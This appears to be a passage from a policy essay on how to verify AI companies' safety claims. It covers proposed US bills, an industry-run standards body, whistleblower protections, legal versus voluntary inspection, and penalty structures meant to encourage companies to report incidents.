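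The first proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Freedman and Hadfield supported it in August because it would license independent organisations to judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risk within acceptable limits. They hoped this would also help an insurance market develop, since insurers now have no trusted assessments of such risks. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has campaigned for this kind of verification. OpenAI backed the bill in September (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The revised version contains no binding federal safety standards.

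Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability could discourage false reassurances even when nobody can prove a lie, because victims would sue over the harm rather than the statement. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

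The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that companies should not be allowed to do research that might kill everyone unless they can show it is safe. This much heavier burden of proof would end the advantage a company gets when outsiders can't prove a danger. But no series of tests can prove that a model lacks an ability, so a strict version of the rule would amount to a ban. Some supporters would welcome a ban, but they should argue for it openly.

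Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want to regulate themselves, and plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but the draft executive order for it did not win enough support in the Trump administration. Not every company likes the idea. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

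The companies are modeling their planned AI body on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry, because the law requires most firms that deal with the public to join. It also answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI body would have no government oversight, and its founders have not said how it would enforce its rules. If a company could leave after a bad verdict without losing anything, membership would do little to make its claims believable. Common standards could still help outsiders, because companies that report the same tests in the same way are easier to compare.

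### Staff who speak out

Employees can see evidence that never reaches an evaluator. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger or a breach of the law to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large companies must also let these employees report concerns anonymously and give them monthly updates on the company's response.

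These protections do not cover social media posts or interviews with journalists. Staff in other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois will have its own protections from January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) says he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

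People who give up a well-paid job to issue a warning probably believe it, but may be wrong. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Newport answered the Anthropic employees by arguing that nobody knows how to build the uncontrollable systems they fear. A resignation can't settle that disagreement, which is about the future of the technology rather than something the employees saw at work.

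A single resignation is also weak evidence that one company is worse than others. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of resigning in public protest even if the company is well run. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

Details that someone can check are much more useful than general judgements. Robinson's comment about the culture is a judgement, and colleagues might disagree with it. If an employee instead said that a manager had removed a particular result from a system card, investigators could ask for the earlier draft. An employee can also tell investigators about records the company has not disclosed, and where to find them.

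Outsiders can infer little from employees' silence about a company's claims. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report, but current employees who speak out could still lose their salaries, shares and friendships.

### Inspection by law or by invitation

An inspector with legal powers can demand files that a company would rather withhold and can return after an unwelcome report, whereas voluntary evaluators cannot count on being allowed to do either. In *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, Johnson (2026) of CalMatters quotes California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan as saying that some evaluators admit they are careful because "we want them to let us back in". A law that California's governor signed in September sets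 requirements for independent verifiers. But *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as voluntary, so it gives verifiers no right of entry.

Voluntary access also has advantages, because willing staff can explain what a confusing measure means and mention evidence a visitor wouldn't have known to request. A company under investigation may answer only the exact question its lawyers receive. Legally required inspection doesn't guarantee that the public sees more, either. The FTC keeps most of what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, so outsiders may be trusting officials instead of METR. Officials have interests of their own, and Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

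Another objection is that officials don't know enough to inspect an AI company. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). California sends incident reports to an office that mainly handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. But the UK's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can recruit people able to test the most capable models. Governments can also hire outside evaluators and give them legal powers. Evaluators need that support because outside testers alone "can't change companies' behavior", as Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht.

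The most serious objection to penalties is that they may discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching its own records, and within three months the FTC was demanding documents about safety incidents. A rival might conclude that it would have been safer not to search. California's 15-day reporting limit starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that never looks may never have to report. New York's 72-hour limit starts when a company has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident happened. This makes obvious signs harder to ignore but still doesn't require a search.

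Suppose a company pays a penalty *f* if it finds and reports a violation itself, and a larger penalty *F* if outsiders find it first, which happens with probability *q*. Ignoring the cost of the search, looking is the cheaper choice only if

*F* > *f* / *q*.

If outsiders would discover 5% of violations, the penalty for an unreported violation must be more than 20 times the penalty for a reported one to give companies a reason to report. Lawmakers can achieve this more easily by reducing the penalty for reported violations than by raising the penalty for unreported ones. American pilots, for example, can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation if they report it to a confidential system within ten days. AI companies that reported violations would still face bad publicity and lawsuits, so leniency from regulators might not be enough. A law could instead require companies to keep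 records of what their models do and search them regularly. Inspectors could then penalise a company for skipping the search, even if nobody knew what it would have found.
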